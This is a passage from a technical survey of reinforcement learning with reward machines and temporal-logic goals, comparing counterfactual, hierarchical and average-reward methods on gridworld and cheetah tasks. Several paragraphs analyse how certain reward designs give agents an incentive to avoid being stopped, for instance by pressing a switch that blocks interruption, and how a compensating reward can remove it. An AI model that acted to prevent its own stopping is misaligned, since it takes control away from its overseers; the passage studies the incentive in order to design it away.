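| Task | Product states | Average reward, no restarts | ζ-sink, with restarts | Bozkurt and colleagues, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
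| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

The average-reward method was the fastest on three of the ten tasks and tied for fastest on a fourth. It was slower on the two largest tasks, so its main advantage is that it can learn when the environment can't be restarted.

### Combining recurring goals with ordinary rewards

A designer may also want the agent to save fuel or collect points while it pursues a recurring goal. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) defines a machine with both ordinary rewards and accepting transitions. The agent must first maximise its probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often. Among the policies that achieve this maximum, it should choose one that maximises its discounted reward.

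Their example is a robot that patrols four rooms, A, B, C and D. A loose electrical wire blocks the path between A and B. The robot can try to fix the wire, but the attempt disables it with probability 1/5. It can instead avoid the wire by going from A to B through D and C, which takes six legs per round instead of four. If the legs are equally long, trying to fix the wire averages 0.8/4 = 0.2 rounds per leg, and avoiding it averages 1/6, or about 0.17. A reward for each round therefore favours attempting the repair. If the designer marks the completion of a round as accepting, avoiding the wire takes priority because it never ends the patrol.

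An optimal policy may not exist under this ordering. Suppose the agent chooses at each step between a, which earns 1, and b, which earns nothing but must occur infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.9, it can earn more than 9.9 by choosing a for 44 steps and b from then on. Switching one step later always earns a little more, but no policy that satisfies the goal reaches the limit of 10.

To find a nearly optimal policy, Hahn and colleagues divide training into two phases. The first gives the ordinary rewards and ends after each step with probability 1 − λ, where λ is their discount factor. The second gives no ordinary rewards but uses the ζ-sink, with a single reward of f for reaching the target. With ζ high enough, the best total is approximately

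discounted reward + f × probability of satisfying the goal

The weight f has to be large enough for the agent to put the goal before ordinary rewards. In the patrol, the repair lowers the probability of success by 0.2. If the ordinary rewards of two policies can differ by at most 10, any f above 50 prevents the agent from accepting that loss. In the experiment, Q-learning found the safe patrol in 350,000 episodes, which took 165 seconds.

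Hahn and colleagues suggest their machines for a boat-racing game in which the agent earns points for hitting targets and may never finish the race. Giving finishing priority over points would ensure that the boat eventually crosses the line, but would not limit how long it takes. As in the example with a and b, a nearly optimal agent could collect points for a very long time first, so the designer would also need a deadline.

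Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, add the two values directly. The agent maximises R + λV, where R is its ordinary discounted return, V is its value under eventual discounting and λ is now a weight. They prove that the goal takes priority if

λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ))

Here R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards per step, and ε is a lower limit on the gap in V between the best policies and all others. For the safe and fast options, the gap is 10 − 8 = 2. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, any λ above 5 is enough. In practice the gap is unknown, and Shah and colleagues tune λ by experiment.

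Even with a correct weight, the agent may still fail to learn the goal. In one test by Shah and colleagues, the agent has to visit red, yellow and green regions repeatedly while avoiding a blue one, and it also receives a reward of 1 for each visit to a small purple region. It finds the purple rewards early and ignores the larger task, which gives a reward only after a complete round. The researchers therefore also reward progress along the automaton's accepting cycles.

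Kazemi and colleagues combine a recurring goal with average reward instead. Their agent collects ordinary rewards, but at each step, with probability β, a random signal lowers its rewards until it takes an accepting transition. When β is small, the agent can spend most of its time collecting ordinary rewards. The agents satisfied the goal with probability 1 on all seven test tasks. On the task where the highest possible average reward was 1, they earned 0.999.

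### Frequency or lasting success

Rewarding frequent success can be appropriate. *Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular Specifications on Continuous-Time MDP* (Falah, Guha and Trivedi, 2023) distinguishes two ways to evaluate the same Büchi automaton. "Satisfaction" is the probability that the run visits good states infinitely often, and "expectation" is the long-run share of time it spends in them.

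They illustrate the choice with a mission to Mars. A single rover should avoid any route that might end in a crevasse, however small the risk. With a fleet of drones, the operator may accept some losses to get more observations overall. If 100 drones take the safe option above, on average 50 of them are in the accepting state at any step. If they take the fast option, about 20 are lost, but the other 80 are in the accepting state at every step.

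The distinction also depends on whether the run can continue forever. Suppose that at every step after the first accepting visit, there is a 10% risk that someone stops the agent. The table shows the value of each option without and with this risk, for γ = ζ = 0.9 and α = 0.8.

| Reward | Safe option: no risk / 10% risk | Fast option: no risk / 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per success, discounted at every step | 5.26 / 2.91 | 8 / 4.21 |
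| Limit average | 0.5 / 0 | 0.8 / 0 |
| ζ-sink | 1 / 0.37 | 0.8 / 0.42 |
| Eventual discounting | 10 / 3.69 | 8 / 4.21 |

With the risk of being stopped, the ζ-sink and eventual discounting both favour the fast option again. This doesn't contradict the theorems. Someone will eventually stop the agent, so every policy satisfies the goal with probability 0. The policies then differ only in the number of successes before the stop, and the fast option has more. Training software can cause the same error if it treats a time limit as termination.

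Eventual discounting also increases what the agent gains by preventing a stop. For the safe option, removing the risk of being stopped is worth 6.31, compared with 2.35 if the reward is discounted at every step. A recurring goal creates this incentive because a stopped agent can't deliver any more mail. The designer can weaken the incentive by adding a "stopped" event that earns 10, the full value of succeeding forever. An agent on the safe option is then indifferent to being stopped. But an agent that has only the fast option prefers to be stopped before it starts, because that option is worth only 8.

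The incentive to avoid being stopped serves no purpose when a goal needs achieving only once. Jackermeier and Abate note that the accepting cycle for such a goal is a single looping state. Under eventual discounting, that loop keeps giving reward after the coffee is delivered, so the agent still has a reason to avoid being stopped. Setting ζ = 0 in the run-ending version from Hahn and colleagues avoids this. The delivery, as the first accepting transition, then gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

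## Learning from counterfactual experiences

The agent has to learn from the machine's rewards, which may be rare. The simplest method is ordinary Q-learning on the product MDP, which Toro Icarte and colleagues call the cross-product baseline. At each step, the agent usually takes the action with the highest value q(s, u, a) in its current pair ⟨s, u⟩, but occasionally takes a random one. The algorithm then updates the value of the action taken.

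Each step therefore changes a single entry in the table. If the agent walks into the office without coffee, it learns that this is a poor way to get coffee. It learns nothing about making deliveries, although it has just found the way to the office.

### One real step, several experiences

Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) make fuller use of the same step. The software knows the whole machine, so it can work out what would have happened if the machine had been in any other state. After the agent takes action a and moves from s to s′, the software does the following for every non-terminal machine state ū:

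1. It finds the next machine state, ū′ = δ_u(ū, L(s, a, s′)).
2. It finds the reward, r̄ = δ_r(ū)(s, a, s′).
3. It moves q(s, ū, a) towards r̄ if s′ or ū′ is terminal, and otherwise towards r̄ + γ max_{a′} q(s′, ū′, a′).

One of these experiences is real. The others only update the table, and the episode continues from the real pair ⟨s′, u′⟩. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' pseudocode, CRM adds only two lines to the baseline.

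In the three-cell corridor, suppose all entries start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The agent starts in the middle without coffee and moves right into the office. The real experience earns a reward of 0. In the counterfactual experience, the agent had coffee, so the same move earns 1 and completes the task. The value of moving right from the middle cell with coffee rises from 0 to 0.5, although the agent has never held coffee.

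The table follows the rest of this episode, in which the agent turns back, fetches the coffee and delivers it.

| Move | Result | Value of delivering from the middle cell: baseline / CRM | Value of leaving the coffee cell with coffee: baseline / CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | in the office without coffee | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 |
| left | in the middle without coffee | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 |
| left | picks up coffee | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 |
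| right | in the middle with coffee | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.225 |
| right | delivers the coffee | 0.5 / 0.75 | 0 / 0.225 |

On the fourth move, CRM already has a value to pass back, so the target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the estimate moves halfway to it. The baseline needs a second delivery before it learns anything about leaving the coffee cell.

Some of the updates are useless. On the second move, for example, CRM also updates the pair "in the office with coffee", which the agent can never reach before a delivery. This takes computing time but does no harm when the values are stored in a table, because reachable pairs lead only to other reachable pairs, so their updates never use that value.

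### Why the experiences are valid

The machine state never affects how the environment responds to an action, so counterfactual experiences don't require guessing about the environment. For example, moving right leads to the office equally often with and without coffee, so a step observed without coffee is a fair sample of what would happen with coffee.

Toro Icarte and colleagues use this fact to prove that CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy in the limit, if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. The standard convergence proof for Q-learning applies unchanged, because each counterfactual experience has the correct probability. The agent only needs to keep trying every action in every environment state, since each visit updates the Q-values for all the machine states.

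The standard proof, as *About Time* states it, also requires the learning rates for each entry to have an infinite sum and their squares to have a finite sum. A constant rate of 0.5 breaks the second condition. This doesn't matter in the corridor, where every move has a fixed result, but with random results the estimates would keep fluctuating.

The software must also choose which machine states to update before the result of the step is known. If it saved time by updating "with coffee" only when the agent got into the office, it would learn only from successes. For a door that opens one time in ten, it would learn a value of 1, although the correct value at γ = 0.9 is about 0.53.

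*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) considers environments where the main assumption fails because past events change the dynamics. In one of its tests, the agent treats a patient by moving around a grid. At each step, the patient's symptoms get worse with probability 0.75 until the agent has visited certain gene sites in the right order. After that, the symptoms improve with probability 0.75. A five-state automaton tracks the sequence. Its first four states share one set of transition probabilities, and the fifth has another.

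A step taken before the change is thus a valid sample for four automaton states, while a step taken after it is valid for only one. Corazza and colleagues update only the states for which a step is valid, which preserves convergence. When the agent knew the automaton, the extra updates raised its average return over the first 100,000 steps by 3.4 points. In a second test, with traffic lights, the gain was 16.2 points. The gain was smaller in the first test partly because each step produced fewer updates. The patient-treating agent soon learned to trigger the change and then spent most of its time in the fifth state, so each step updated an average of only 2.3 automaton states, compared with 5.7 in the traffic test.

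### One network or several

CRM developed from Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which Toro Icarte and colleagues published in 2018. QRM keeps a separate Q-function q_u(s, a) for each machine state u and updates all of them after every step. It can also use the same step to update the Q-functions for several tasks. For example, if the agent passes the office while patrolling, QRM also uses that step to improve its policies for delivering coffee and mail.

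QRM and CRM are identical when the values are stored in tables, because splitting one table into several doesn't change any entry. They differ when neural networks estimate the values. QRM trains one network per machine state, and each network's targets may come from another network. CRM trains a single network that receives the machine state as an input. That network can share what it learns between machine states, but it has to represent all their policies at once.

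Toro Icarte and colleagues tested QRM and CRM on a task where the agent had to touch moving coloured balls in a given order. The two methods performed similarly, but CRM needed a larger network. QRM used networks with six layers of 64 units, and CRM used one with three layers of 1,024 units. Excluding the input and output layers, each QRM network had about 20,000 weights and the CRM network had about 2.1 million.

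CRM is much easier to implement. Learners such as DQN store experiences in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, so CRM only requires adding the counterfactual experiences to the buffer. The learner must be off-policy, because the agent chose its action for the real machine state and might have acted differently in another. Neither method keeps the convergence guarantee once a neural network replaces the table.

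### How endings affect the data

CRM generates no experiences that start in a terminal machine state, so the table needs no entries for terminal states. A counterfactual experience can still lead to a terminal state, as in the first move above. The target for that experience is the reward alone, but the real episode continues.

Each experience therefore needs its own ending signal. If the software copies the signal from the real step to all the others, then when the agent delivers coffee, the counterfactual experience without coffee is also marked as finished, with a reward of 0. The algorithm then undervalues walking through the office to fetch coffee. But if the environment reaches a terminal state, the ending applies to every machine state. At a time limit, each experience keeps its continuation value unless its own next machine state is terminal.

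When the real machine terminates, no machine state gets new data until the next episode. With a silent sink, the episode continues without further reward, so data collection continues too. After the delivery, the agent can wander around the corridor, and each step still trains the entries for "no coffee" and "coffee". If the machine instead gives reward only while the agent is in the office, the episode also continues, but the agent has a reason to stand still there, and its steps add little new information.

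The effect is larger for a paying sink. It is a non-terminal state, so CRM trains it at every step from the beginning of the first episode. Each step produces an experience in which the machine was already in the sink, paid 1 and stayed there. With a learning rate of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, a round of updates to all the sink's entries changes their value v to

v + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9v − v) = 0.5 + 0.95v

The value starts at 0 and is 10 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) after n rounds. It is 4.0 after 10 rounds and 9.0 after 45, and it approaches 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The corridor has three cells and two actions, so each round takes at least six steps and 45 rounds take at least 270. The agent doesn't have to make a delivery, or even find the coffee, during those steps.

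By then, an empty-handed walk into the office gives "deliver from the middle cell" a target of 1 + 0.9 × 9.0 = 9.1. At the first delivery, the baseline's sink entries are still 0, so its target is 1. The baseline learns the value of the sink only from steps the agent takes after delivering.

CRM can also teach the agent to avoid interruption after the goal before it has ever reached the goal. Suppose someone sometimes stops the run, the software treats this as termination, and the agent can press a switch that prevents it. If the run stops while the agent is still looking for coffee, CRM also generates an experience of the same stop in the sink state, where the agent receives a reward of 1 per step after delivery. The target there is 1 instead of 1 + 0.9v because the stop removes all later reward. CRM likewise generates experiences of pressing the switch in the sink state. An agent that has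 seen both stops and switch presses can therefore have learned to protect its future rewards by its first delivery, whereas the baseline would have to experience both after a delivery.

If the machine state after delivery is terminal, the Q-table has no entries for it. If that state is instead a sink that gives no reward, its entries stay at 0 when they are initialized to 0. When they are initialized higher, CRM starts lowering them immediately, before the agent makes its first delivery.

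### Replay for LTL goals

Voloshin and colleagues extend the idea to the automata for LTL goals that must hold over an infinite run. Their method, LTL-guided counterfactual experience replay, adds one experience for every automaton state, including the accepting ones, at each recorded step. The reward is 1 if the next automaton state is accepting and 0 otherwise.

If the automaton allows jumps, the software can also add every possible jump at every recorded state, even those the agent never made, because a jump leaves s unchanged and its result is known.

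Policy-gradient methods use the total reward up to the end of a run, so they need whole trajectories rather than single steps. Voloshin and colleagues create these by keeping the recorded environment states and actions, starting the automaton in each of its states in turn, and following the labels from there. They then add versions with a jump at each point where one is possible. For FG office, whose automaton has three states and one jump, a 100-step run gives three trajectories without a jump and about 100 with one.

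The researchers compared learners with and without the replay on grid tasks, on reaching or alternating between regions of a plane, and on driving a simulated car around a circular track. The replay clearly sped up learning in every environment except the driving one. In the alternating task, for example, an agent without replay earns nothing until it has visited both the yellow and the red region, but replay lets it learn to reach each region separately. The evidence for the final policies is weaker, because in continuous environments the researchers could judge success only by watching the agents, not by computing the probability of satisfying the formula.

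Replaying the accepting states has the same effect as training a sink state that gives reward at every step. For F office, the value of the accepting state approaches 1/(1 − γ) before the agent has ever reached the office. Replay doesn't help with dead ends whose initial values are above 0, because updates under eventual discounting never change those values.

### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Machines with more memory have too many alternatives to replay. The timed machines of *About Time* include clocks, and the agent can choose to wait before it acts. Waiting doesn't change the environment, so the software can vary the clock values and the waiting time as well as the machine state. Two machine states, 21 clock values and 21 possible waiting times would produce 882 experiences per step. The method therefore uses only clock values close to the real one, usually less than 5 away, and waiting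 times that allow some transition of the machine. In the experiments, this consistently gave higher returns than learning without counterfactuals.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* adds a counter to the product, which increases the number of states to explore. The thesis uses counterfactual experiences for every automaton state to offset this increase.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a task using an automaton that can count. Plain Q-learning failed to learn the task, but a counterfactual version succeeded. The paper's own machines use a stack, a memory in which only the top item is directly accessible. An agent that observed only the top of the stack also learned the task, without counterfactuals, while one that observed the whole stack did not. A smaller state space can therefore sometimes make a task learnable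 without counterfactuals. The paper leaves a counterfactual method for stacks to future work.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, give each of several agents its own goal and automaton. They adapt the replay of Voloshin and colleagues as an optional part of training and apply it to each agent's automaton separately. Three agents with four automaton states each therefore have 12 alternatives to replay instead of 64 combinations. The agents receive rewards only at the end of the episode, so replaying an accepting state doesn't build up a value of 1/(1 − γ), as it would in a sink state that gives a reward of 1 at every step.

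Counterfactual learning can also work while the reward machine is still uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) runs QRM with its current guess at a reward machine with noisy rewards, and revises the guess when the observed rewards are inconsistent with it. Until the guess is right, the counterfactual rewards may be wrong. Corazza and colleagues face a similar problem when their agent has to infer the automaton, because a wrong guess about which dynamics apply can spread one misleading sample to several automaton states.

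A model-based learner such as QR-Max can use the independence of machine and environment more directly. Trapasso and colleagues also tested QR-MaxRM, a variant for a known reward machine, which needs even fewer steps.

### When counterfactual experiences help little

CRM helps most when the agent, while working on one part of a task, often happens to do another part. If the agent must collect ten items in any order and take them to the office, picking up one item provides useful experience for all 512 machine states in which that item is missing. Any visit to the office also produces a counterfactual reward for the state in which the agent holds all ten.

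In other tasks, this can't happen. Toro Icarte and colleagues designed one in which a simulated cheetah can only reach point F, where it receives its only large reward, by running past points B, C, D and E. The machine advances at each point, so by the time the cheetah reaches F, the real machine is already in the state that gives the reward. Pretending that the machine was in another state doesn't make a reward any more likely. CRM helped a little in this task, but unreliably.

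The same would be true in a corridor where the coffee lay between the agent and the office. The agent would never reach the office without coffee, so it would have no early visits to learn from.

CRM also can't generate experience from environment states the agent has never visited. In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car on parking tasks and found that CRM alone helped little when the goal was hard to discover. They combined it with hindsight experience replay, which treats the state where a failed run ended as if it had been the goal. With a four-state automaton, each run then gives eight artificial ones. On the hardest parking task, only this combination learned a successful policy.

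Even when the extra experiences are useful, they take time to process. CRM makes one update per machine state, so the 1,024-state machine for ten items needs 1,024 updates for every real step. The extra computation is worthwhile if each step means moving a physical robot, but it may not be if the environment is a fast simulator.

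## Hierarchical learning, and how the methods compare in experiments

Counterfactual experiences help little when the agent can reach the reward only by passing through every stage of the task in order. The reward machine is still useful then, because each of its transitions can serve as a smaller task with its own reward. In hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), Toro Icarte and colleagues train one policy for each transition and a higher-level policy that chooses among them.

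### Options and the two levels of learning

HRM builds on the options framework, which Sutton, Precup and Singh published in 1999. An option is a way of acting for several steps at a time. It has three parts:

- a start set, containing the states in which the agent may begin the option
- a policy, which chooses the actions while the option runs
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state

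HRM creates an option ⟨u, u_t⟩ for every transition from a machine state u to a machine state u_t, including transitions from a state to itself. The agent can start this option in any environment state when the machine is in u. The option ends when the machine leaves u, even if it moves to a state other than u_t, or when the environment reaches a terminal state.

The machine for delivering both coffee and mail has four non-terminal states and nine options. Five change the machine's state: fetching the coffee first, fetching the mail first, fetching the coffee after the mail, fetching the mail after the coffee, and delivering both. The other four are self-loop options, which keep the machine in the same state.

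Each option trains on its own reward:

r_{u,u_t}(s, a, s′) = δ_r(u)(s, a, s′) + bonus

The bonus is r⁺ if the machine moves to u_t, r⁻ if it moves to some other new state, and 0 if it stays in u. Self-loop options get no bonus. The printed formula differs from this explanation because it adds r⁻ on every step that doesn't reach u_t, even when the machine stays in u. Toro Icarte and colleagues set r⁺ = 1 and r⁻ = 0 in their gridworld tests, where the two versions agree. With a negative r⁻, the printed formula would penalize every step of the option before its last.

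All the options learn from every real step, through counterfactual experiences. The higher-level policy learns only when the current option ends. If the option started in ⟨s, u⟩, ran for k steps and ended in ⟨s′, u′⟩, the estimate q(s, u, u_t) moves towards

r_0 + γ r_1 + … + γ^{k−1} r_{k−1} + γ^k max_{u_t′} q(s′, u′, u_t′)

These are the machine's rewards without the bonuses. The last term drops out if the episode has ended. In the three-cell corridor, delivering from the coffee cell takes two steps and has a higher-level value of 0.9. Fetching the coffee from the start takes one step and has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the same as in the product MDP.

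In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues used hierarchical learning only as a baseline, with options they picked by hand. HRM instead derives its options from the reward machine. *The Logical Options Framework* (2021) also combines options with an automaton. It splits an LTL formula into safety rules and subgoals the agent must achieve, and it penalizes the agent for breaking a rule.

### The nearest coffee

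HRM can converge to a worse policy than Q-learning on the product MDP. For example, suppose a corridor has cells numbered 0 to 7 from west to east, with coffee in cells 0 and 5 and the office in cell 7. The agent starts in cell 2. With γ = 0.9 and r⁺ = 1, the routes through the two coffee cells compare as follows.

| Route | Moves to the coffee | Return of the "fetch coffee" option | Moves to the delivery | Return for the whole task |
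|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee in cell 0 | 2 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.43 |
| Coffee in cell 5 | 3 | 0.81 | 5 | 0.66 |

The option's return is higher for the nearer coffee, so its policy takes the agent west. More training can't correct this. The machine has only one transition from "no coffee" to "coffee", so the higher-level policy has no other way to get coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the same mistake on their office map.

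A designer can avoid this problem by labelling the two coffee cells differently and giving the machine a separate state for each. The higher-level policy then has two options and chooses the eastern one. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (Saha, Deb and colleagues, 2026) uses similar options on the office grid: one for each of two coffee locations, one for the mail and one for the office.

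The designer can also replace the fixed bonus with the value of the state where the option ends. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) includes such an "exit reward" in its general model of hierarchical learning. In the corridor, the option's returns would be 0.81 × 0.53 = 0.43 for the western coffee and 0.73 × 0.9 = 0.66 for the eastern coffee, which are the returns for the whole task. However, the option would no longer be an independent task, because its reward would change as the agent learned more about the later stages.

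### Choosing again before an option ends

HRM also loses reward by running each option to its end. Suppose the agent is on its way to the mail when it slips and lands next to the coffee. Fetching the coffee first may now be better, but the agent can't choose again until the machine changes state.

Liu and Jing separate two losses that result from this rule. One comes from running options to the end when the agent acts, and the other from training the higher-level policy on the assumption that it will do so. In a small gridworld where each step costs 1, they calculate these returns:

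| How the higher-level policy was trained | Options run to their end | New choice at every step |
|---|---|---|
| For options that run to their end | −12 | −11 |
| For a new choice at every step | −14 | −8 |

They prove that in a two-level hierarchy like HRM's, choosing an option again at every step never lowers the return of a higher-level policy that is optimal when each option runs to the end. Choosing again wouldn't help with the coffee in cell 5, though, because the only relevant option still leads to cell 0.

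These experiments use other hierarchical learners instead of reward machines. In one gridworld with eight options, a third of the agent's moves took it to a random neighbouring cell instead of the intended one. The trained agent needed 28.9 steps on average to reach the goal when it ran each option to its end, and 23.4 when it chose an option again at every step. An agent trained for choosing at every step needed 16.8. That agent still ran its options to the end while collecting training data, which helps exploration because it keeps the agent moving towards one place for a while. On a simulated cheetah, the average gains were 0.5% with two options and 7.4% with eight, which is small compared with the variation between runs.

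### Sinks and self-loops

Under the stopping rule, the self-loop option in an accepting sink never ends unless the environment reaches a terminal state, because the machine never leaves the sink. Without a terminal state, HRM therefore never updates the sink's higher-level value. If the sink gives a reward of 1 per step, its value at γ = 0.9 is 10, and a delivery made on the next move should also have a value of 10. But the target for that delivery is 1 if the higher-level table starts at 0, and 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 if it starts at 2, as in the 2022 gridworld tests.

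The self-loop option has its own table, which HRM updates at every step, and its values do approach 10. The agent's actions in the sink therefore reflect the continuing reward, including any incentive to avoid interruption, but its higher-level choices before the delivery do not. A terminal state avoids this mismatch because the values at both levels then correctly include no reward from after the delivery.

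Saha and colleagues exclude such endless options in their proof that hierarchical learning converges under average reward. They require every option to have some chance of ending, and the square of its duration to have a finite average. If the machine has terminal states, they restart both the machine and the environment each time it reaches one, which changes the agent's average reward. In the three-cell corridor, a single delivery gives a limit average of 0, but with restarts the agent delivers every three moves and averages 1/3.

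Toro Icarte and colleagues left out the self-loop options in their experiments because no optimal higher-level policy in their tasks needed one. They also left out options that lead to bad endings, such as breaking a decoration. The self-loop is the only option in a sink state, so removing it leaves the agent with no options there.

Removing self-loops can also change what an agent does before it reaches the goal. With a bonus b for every step, an optimal agent holding coffee outside the office waits there forever if b is greater than 1/9. Without the self-loop, HRM has only the "deliver" option, whose reward includes r⁺ = 1. Delivering is worth 2 + b and waiting forever is worth 10b, so HRM delivers up to b = 2/9. Between 1/9 and 2/9, HRM therefore delivers, as the designer probably wanted, although waiting earns more. Above 2/9, the "deliver" option waits forever. Removing self-loops is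 safe only if their rewards are not worth collecting.

### The experiments of 2022

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared HRM and CRM with the cross-product baseline. They measured the average reward per step instead of the discounted return, which exaggerates small differences. If the best policy takes 100 steps and another takes 104, the second earns 0.96 of the best policy's average reward, but only 0.66 of its discounted return at γ = 0.9 and 0.41 at γ = 0.8.

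In the office gridworld, the agent cycled through four tasks, all of which required avoiding the decorations: delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and patrolling A, B, C and D. Over 60 independent runs, CRM quickly learned to solve all the tasks optimally, far ahead of the baseline. HRM improved faster than CRM at first but settled on worse policies. In another 60 runs, the agent trained only on delivering both items. The methods ranked in the same order, but CRM's lead over the baseline was smaller because it could no longer reuse steps across tasks.

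The differences were larger in a grid modelled on Minecraft, where the agent gathers materials and makes objects from them. To make a bridge, for example, it must collect iron and wood in either order and then use a factory. The experiments covered ten such tasks on ten random maps, with six runs per map. Rewards were so rare that plain Q-learning had little chance of finding them.

In the water world, where the agent must touch moving balls in order, the methods used neural networks instead of tables. The experiments covered ten maps, with two runs on each. CRM again reached the best policies, both when learning ten tasks together and when learning one of the hardest tasks alone. With ten tasks, HRM again learned faster at the start.

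Two tasks with a simulated cheetah show when each method works well. In the first, the cheetah has 1,000 steps and earns a reward of 1,000 for every lap between points A and B. Averaged over 20 runs, CRM completed about nine laps by the end of training and HRM about six. The HRM agent ran at full speed to each point and overshot it before it could turn around, while the CRM agent learned to slow down in advance. The baseline did no better than a random policy, even after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation.

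In the second task, the agent runs past B, C, D and E to point F. HRM was the best method, reaching F in fewer than 90 steps. CRM was unreliable and needed about 120 steps in some runs. HRM's options receive a bonus at every point along the way, so the agent can start learning before it finds F. Running to each point as fast as possible is also close to the best way to reach F, so the options' short-sightedness does little harm.

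### What shaping and the extra updates cost

Toro Icarte and colleagues also tested each method with automated reward shaping. In the two gridworlds, shaping helped Q-learning and CRM but not HRM, and in the office it made HRM worse. In the water world with ten tasks, it made all three methods worse.

They were not certain why shaping hurt HRM. One possible reason, if the options also train on the shaped rewards, is that shaping cancels most of the bonus. In the coffee task at γ = 0.9, waiting without coffee earns 0.09 per step and the pick-up earns no shaping reward. An option that fetches the coffee on step k then has a return of

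0.9 + (r⁺ − 0.9) × 0.9^{k−1}

while waiting forever earns 0.9. With r⁺ = 1, the advantage of fetching the coffee is only a tenth of what it is without shaping. With r⁺ below 0.9, the option's policy would never fetch it. This fits their observation that shaping could slightly improve HRM for some combinations of r⁺ and initial values.

CRM and HRM need fewer steps in the environment but usually more computation. For every step, the baseline makes one update, CRM makes one per machine state and HRM makes one per option. These are the average running times without shaping:

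| Experiment | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
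| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| Cheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Cheetah, reaching F | 7.1 hours | 7.4 hours | 5.7 hours |

Computing time rises steeply with several tasks, because the software generates experiences for every task's machine at every step. The updates can run in parallel, so better hardware reduces the gap. On the cheetah tasks, HRM was the fastest of the three.

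### Many subtasks in any order

The 2022 tasks had small reward machines. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025) tested the same methods on tasks with more parts, which the agent can complete in any order. The errand with ten items has 1,024 machine states, and HRM needs 5,121 options for it even without self-loops.

The QCoRM method instead learns one policy per subtask, which makes 11 for the ten items and the office. A higher level estimates how many steps would remain in the whole task after choosing each subtask, and picks the subtask with the lowest estimate. In a two-box example, it chooses box 2 first because that leaves 10 steps, while choosing box 1 first leaves 12. The number of estimates still grows exponentially, but each is a single number that takes very little time to update.

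To keep its policies from being short-sighted, QCoRM lowers the reward for a subtask if the whole episode was longer than the best one so far. If ordinary steps earn nothing, the reward falls from 1 to γ^{δ+1}, where δ is the number of extra steps in the episode or the number of steps by which the subtask was shorter than in the best episode, whichever is larger. In the corridor with two coffee cells, the best episode takes five moves and the western route takes nine, so δ = 4. With γ = 0.9, fetching the western coffee earns 0.9⁵ = 0.59 on the second move, which is worth 0.53 after discounting. Fetching the eastern coffee earns 1 on the third move, which is worth 0.81 after discounting, so the policy goes east.

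QCoRM can't guarantee an optimal policy for every task, because its policy for a subtask doesn't depend on what comes next. Levina and colleagues state that it keeps the optimality guarantee of tabular Q-learning, but a small example shows otherwise. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a five-cell corridor with an office at each end and coffee in the cell next to each office. It must bring coffee to the western office, return to the middle, then bring another coffee to the eastern office. The best plan takes six moves, going west for the first coffee and east for the second. A single deterministic "fetch coffee" policy goes the same way from the middle both times, which takes eight moves.

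In the experiments, Levina and colleagues gave each method one million steps and 40 hours, and compared medians over ten runs.

- On a 10 × 10 grid, the agent had to bring boxes to a station one at a time. HRM was the fastest with two boxes but didn't converge with eight. QCoRM found an optimal policy in both cases, ahead of CRM.
- In the office, the agent had to bring coffee to between two and six offices. HRM again settled on worse policies, and QCoRM learned faster than CRM.
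- In the water world, QCoRM was the fastest, followed by CRM. HRM came next but with worse final policies.
- CRM learned faster than QCoRM at first when the cheetah had to reach three points in any order. Only QCoRM managed four.

The box task also shows a limit of CRM. Boxes disappear when the agent collects them, so after it takes box 1, visiting that cell no longer shows what would happen if the box were still there. The machine state and the environment are no longer independent, so some counterfactual experiences are wrong. Levina and colleagues therefore generated experiences only for machine states the agent could still reach, which left CRM with less data as the task progressed.

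The running times of CRM and HRM grew exponentially with the number of subtasks, while QCoRM's grew linearly. With more than five boxes, the ordinary reward machines did not fit in the available memory.

Levina and colleagues also tested QCoRM with a fixed reward of 1 for each subtask. This version settled on worse policies in the water world, and its cheetah no longer slowed down before the leftmost point. HRM has the same weakness, so the test suggests that the fixed reward, rather than the division into subtasks, causes much of HRM's poorer performance.

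### Newer hierarchies and guarantees

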